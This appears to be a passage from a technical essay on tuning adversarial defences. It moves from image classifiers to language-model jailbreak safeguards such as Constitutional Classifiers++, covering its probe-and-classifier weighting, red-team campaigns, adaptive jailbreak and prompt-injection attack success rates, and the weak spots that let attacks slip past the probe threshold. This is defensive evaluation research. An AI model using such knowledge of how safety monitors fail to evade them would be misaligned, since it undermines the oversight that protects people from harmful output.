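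An exact attack is a special case, because the attacker maximises the same loss that the designer minimises. Pinot and colleagues define a pure Nash equilibrium as a classifier and an attack that are each the best response to the other. The classifier in such a pair is optimal, because every other classifier has at least as high a loss under the equilibrium attack, and the worst attack on that other classifier can only raise its loss. So if replacement with an exact attack settles on one setting, that setting is the best on the grid.

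Replacement may never settle. The example with u and v has no pure equilibrium. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) shows that, in a simple model of adversarial training, alternating between the best attack and the best classifier may not reach an equilibrium, even though a unique one exists and gives a robust classifier.

With an imperfect attack, a stable setting can again be a poor one. Suppose setting a has a loss of 1 under u and 5 under v, while setting b has a loss of 2 under both. If the attack on a only ever finds u, tuning on u returns a every time. Setting a then looks stable with a loss of 1, but its true loss is 5, so b would have been better. Accumulation fails in the same way unless an attack on some other setting finds v.

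#### Retraining on past data

In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024), Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues train each new model on a weighted average of the datasets from earlier rounds. Under conditions related to those of the original theorem, ordinary retraining is guaranteed to converge when a measure of the feedback's strength is below 1. Averaging the last two datasets raises that limit to about 1.155.

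In a credit-scoring simulation, using two datasets instead of one nearly halved the change in loss after each deployment, particularly in the early rounds. Each further dataset helped less, while time and memory grew in proportion to the number of datasets. Khorsandi and colleagues also proved that, under the original theorem's conditions, for some problems no weighting of past datasets can reduce the factor per round to less than half its usual bound.

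Averaging would not solve the tuning problem. In the example with u and v, all three settings have an average loss of 2, so the average gives no reason to prefer c. Averaging helps retraining reach a stable model, but the designer of a mixed classifier wants the lowest worst-case loss, and so has to keep the worst perturbation for each image.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, come closer to that aim. They consider a lender that observes repayment only for the applicants it accepts. Retraining on accepted applicants alone can lead to a model at the wrong end of the allowed range, even if applicants never react to the model. Valdrighi and colleagues instead assume a range of possible repayment rates for rejected applicants, narrow it using data from earlier rounds, and minimise a worst-case loss.

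Both methods use old data to tighten a bound. The lender lowers a loss that starts out too pessimistic, while accumulation raises an objective that starts out too optimistic.

### Attacking the whole mixture inside the loop

The earlier remedies that correct s, p and c still rely on the margin threshold, which assumes the attacker has completely fooled the standard classifier. The designer can drop that assumption by attacking the full mixture in every round and tuning on its actual accuracy.

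The search then needs candidate values for α as well as for s, p and c. With eight values of each, the grid has 4,096 settings. For each perturbed image, the designer stores the robust classifier's logits and the standard classifier's predicted class, which is enough to compute any candidate mixture's prediction without running the networks again.

An image counts as robust at a given setting only if that mixture classifies it correctly under every perturbation stored so far. This gives an upper limit on the mixture's robust accuracy, and the limit falls as perturbations accumulate. Each round has three steps:

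1. Discard every setting whose upper limit is below the target for robust accuracy.
2. Choose the remaining setting with the highest clean accuracy, which needs no attack to measure.
3. Attack that mixture. Stop if it still meets the target, and otherwise add the new perturbations to the list.

If the chosen mixture passes an exact attack, it is the best setting on the grid, because every setting with higher clean accuracy has already failed. If it fails, the new perturbations exclude it, and probably similar settings, from all later rounds. This version is closer to Mutapcic and Boyd's method, since each attack removes settings that violate a constraint.

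Every attack now has to run both networks. According to the operation counts that Bai and colleagues report, one pass through the mixture takes 25% more computation than one pass through the robust classifier on CIFAR-10, 39% more on CIFAR-100 and twice as much on ImageNet. If time rises in proportion, ten rounds on ImageNet would take about 57 hours instead of 28.

The designer also can no longer reset α without running the attack again, because changing α now changes the model under attack. The results now depend on the standard classifier too, so replacing it with a better one means restarting the whole search.

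The attack needs the smoother substitute mixture described earlier, rebuilt in each round with the current s, p and c. Without it, the loop could accept a setting that fails. On CIFAR-100, the mixture exceeded its robustness target under the weaker attack but fell short under the stronger one, so a loop using the weaker attack would have stopped when another round was needed.

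## Language-model safeguards tuned on collected attacks

Constitutional Classifiers++, which Anthropic introduced in January 2026, combines two classifiers using a fixed weight, much as MixedNUTS does. It protects a language model from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to give harmful help despite its safety training, in this case help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) optimised the weight on a fixed collection of attacks and later tested a finished system on new ones.

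### The probe, the classifier and the threshold

One component is a linear probe. As the protected model writes a reply, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, for each word or piece of a word. The probe multiplies every activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a logit, which is high if the exchange looks harmful. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

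The other component is an external classifier, a separate language model fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. It reads the prompt and the reply together. Running it on every exchange would be expensive, so the system calls it only when the probe's score passes a threshold. The final score for those exchanges is

0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

and the system blocks the reply if this is high enough. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the external classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries.

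Suppose the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −1. The production weights give a score of 1.2, and equal weights would give 1.0. Moving 0.05 of the weight from one component to the other changes the score by 0.05 times the difference between the logits, so it changes the blocking decision only for exchanges already close to the threshold.

Unlike MixedNUTS, Constitutional Classifiers++ averages logits rather than probabilities, so it has no equivalent of the margin threshold. If an attacker drives the probe's logit down to −10, a classifier logit of 5 still leaves the final score negative, at −3.25. The external classifier would probably never run on that exchange anyway, since the probe's score determines which exchanges reach it. Changing the weight does nothing against an attack that keeps the probe's score below the first threshold.

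### A weight fitted to 7,000 exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues collected about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had tried to extract harmful information. They left out red-teamers whose exchanges had ever been used to train classifiers. They counted an attack as successful if an automated grader rated the reply harmful and the safeguard never flagged it.

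For each pair of classifiers, they chose the weight α that gave the lowest attack success on this set. They calibrated every system to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and then reported attack success on the same 7,000 exchanges. Choosing α this way uses a surrogate objective in the sense used for MixedNUTS, because the attacks stay fixed as α varies.

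Tuning and testing on the same set favours the pair, because α can be 0 or 1 and so an optimised pair can never score worse on that set than the better of the two classifiers alone. Choosing on test data can inflate a result, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) show in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They trained each probe from 100 random starting points and used separate validation data to pick one. The starting point that scored best on the test data often did much better there than the one they had picked.

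The bias is probably small for Constitutional Classifiers++, which has only one weight to fit. Equal weights for the probe and the external classifier were near-optimal, so a designer who had never seen the exchanges could have chosen 0.5 and done about as well.

Cunningham and colleagues do not say how they chose 0.55 and 0.45 for production. The production probe also uses the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the probe in the tuning experiment used those of Claude Sonnet 4, so the best weight may differ slightly between them.

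They also do not say which systems the red-teamers were attacking when they wrote the 7,000 exchanges. This matters more, because red-teamers adapt to the safeguard they are attacking. The three earlier systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested used only external classifiers. If the exchanges came from those tests, the attackers had learned to evade external classifiers but had never faced a probe. The probe would then look stronger than it is, and tuning would give it too much weight.

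The probe would also look more independent of the external classifier than it is. On the red-team exchanges, the probe's predictions correlated less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' predictions did with each other. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the probe picks up signals the external classifiers miss. They may well be right, but the second network in boosted adversarial training also seemed to complement the first until someone attacked it directly. Neither component would have had this advantage if the red-teamers had instead been attacking an unguarded model.

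### The test of the finished system

Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system and made about 198,000 attempts. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody found an attack that got it to answer all eight.

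These attackers faced the finished system, so their failure is better evidence of its robustness than low attack success on old exchanges. The system also had the lowest discovery rate of the four.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 |
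| Two external classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 |
| Probe and external classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 |

The counts are too small to rank the last three systems. If the production system were exactly as vulnerable as the one with two external classifiers, 198,000 attempts would yield 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none almost half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, they would yield one or none about 12% of the time. These estimates treat the attempts as independent, which they are not. The tests also differed, because Cunningham and colleagues raised the maximum bounty and replaced four of the eight questions before testing the third system.

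None of this measures the objective gap, because the discovery rate and attack success on stored exchanges count different things. A strategy that reliably gets four questions answered raises attack success but adds nothing to the discovery rate. A long search lowers the discovery rate, even if the strategy it produces works every time. The probe alone let through about 1.4% of the stored exchanges, or 14 per thousand, and it would make no sense to subtract that from 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand attempts.

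The discovery rate also depends heavily on who is attacking. Bounty hunters found no strategy that got the system with two external classifiers to answer all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty programme used automated tools and a lot of effort to find universal jailbreaks for it. According to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's automated red-teaming system found its first substantive leak of reasoning information in 435 requests, while human experts had needed about 102,200. That is 2.3 discoveries per thousand requests for the automated system and 0.01 for the human experts.

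The first generation of the safeguard did well on synthetic evaluations and less well in a public challenge. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming, and an updated version that Anthropic tested on synthetic evaluations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the classifiers reduced jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%. A public challenge then drew 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. A designer could not have predicted this result from the 4.4% success rate.

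### What differs from images

Attacks on text have no perturbation limit. An attacker can rewrite the whole prompt, as long as the reply is still useful for causing harm.

Attackers face no strict limit, but jailbreaks tend to make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks with Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and its score fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. The loss varies a lot between jailbreaks, so attackers can probably find new ones that do less damage to the model's answers.

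Without a limit on the attack, there is no well-defined worst case to compute. Image attacks often miss the worst perturbation too, but they search an agreed region, and AutoAttack gives designers a common standard. The result of a human red-teaming campaign depends on the participants, their skill and the prize money. If T comes from such a campaign, both T and the regret bound may be far below their true values.

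Even the inequality S ≤ T can fail. With images, the designer can guarantee it by keeping the worse perturbation for each image, but attack success on text is an average over attempts. If the new red-teamers are less skilled, or spend most of their attempts exploring, the average can fall even though the system is no safer. The designer could restore the inequality by recording, for each question, the most harmful reply that any old or new attempt got past the safeguard, but with eight questions this measure would be very coarse.

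Human attackers are also slow. Repeating the 1,736-hour test for eight values of α would take about seven years of full-time work, and repeating it for a grid of 512 settings, as in MixedNUTS, would take more than 400 years.

### Fixed and fresh attacks on the same safeguards

Several recent studies have tested text safeguards on both old and new attacks. Kramár and colleagues did this with 16 classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used existing jailbreaks for one test set and had Gemini 2.5 Pro generate new attacks for another. The probe they selected for further experiments missed fewer of the existing attacks than Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier (2.41% versus 8.74%), but more of the new ones (42.46% versus 20.65%).

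Across all 16 classifiers, the Spearman rank correlation between the two miss rates, calculated from the published figures, is only about 0.22. Part of that correlation comes from one classifier that had the lowest miss rate on both sets but also flagged 44% of long harmless prompts.

Changing the kind of attack was enough to reverse the classifiers' ranking. Kramár and colleagues did not tailor the new attacks to any of the classifiers. They also set the probes' thresholds on other data, so the probe's result can't be due to a threshold fitted to the existing jailbreaks.

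Attacks that adapt to the safeguard can also change how safeguards rank. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) compares two defences that were indistinguishable under fixed attacks. Once the attacker adapted, the attack success rate was 16.3% against one and 31.3% against the other.

The size of the increase also depended on the protected model. The layered defence has the protected model check its own output, and attack success against this defence rose by 7.7 points on a Llama model but by 35.3 points, to 45.0%, on a Qwen model. A probe similarly depends on the protected model, which is a reason to repeat the tuning when moving the probe from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5.

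*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) examines defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the model reads. For each defence, it records the success rate of the most successful attack. The average of these rates rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on a Llama model. The adaptive attacks ran only on a subset of 40 vulnerable cases for each model, so part of the increase may come from the choice of cases.

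Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) reported the largest increases in attack success when they attacked 12 published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. The original evaluations had reported attack success near zero for most of the defences, while the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most. But Nasr and colleagues put far more effort into their attacks than the original evaluators had. Some of the increase would probably have appeared even if they had attacked a different system with the same effort and then transferred the results. The objective gap should include only the part of the increase that comes from targeting the right system.

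### How to measure the gap

A designer can separate the two by randomly assigning red-teamers to two groups with the same questions, time and rewards. One group attacks the system that produced the stored exchanges, and the other attacks the finished system, with its weight, thresholds and protected model frozen. The designer then runs both groups' prompts through the finished system and grades all the replies the same way.

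The gap is the difference in attack success between the groups. The groups are equally skilled on average, so the gap reflects what the attackers were aiming at. One red-teamer's attempts tend to resemble each other, so the error bar should be computed by resampling red-teamers rather than individual exchanges.

The designer should also save both logits for every new exchange. Rescoring the exchanges at other values of α shows whether 0.55 is still close to the best, although any value that scores better must be tested with new attacks on a system that uses it. Cunningham and colleagues already have about 198,000 attempts against the finished system, which could supply one side of the comparison. They have published only the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, not the attack success rate.

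Automation makes repeating the test at several weights more practical. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that automated red-teaming matched or beat the best bounty submission in 24 to 48 hours on all 24 combinations of eight questions and three later generations of production classifiers. An automated attacker can also apply the same skill and effort at every weight, whereas people improve with practice.
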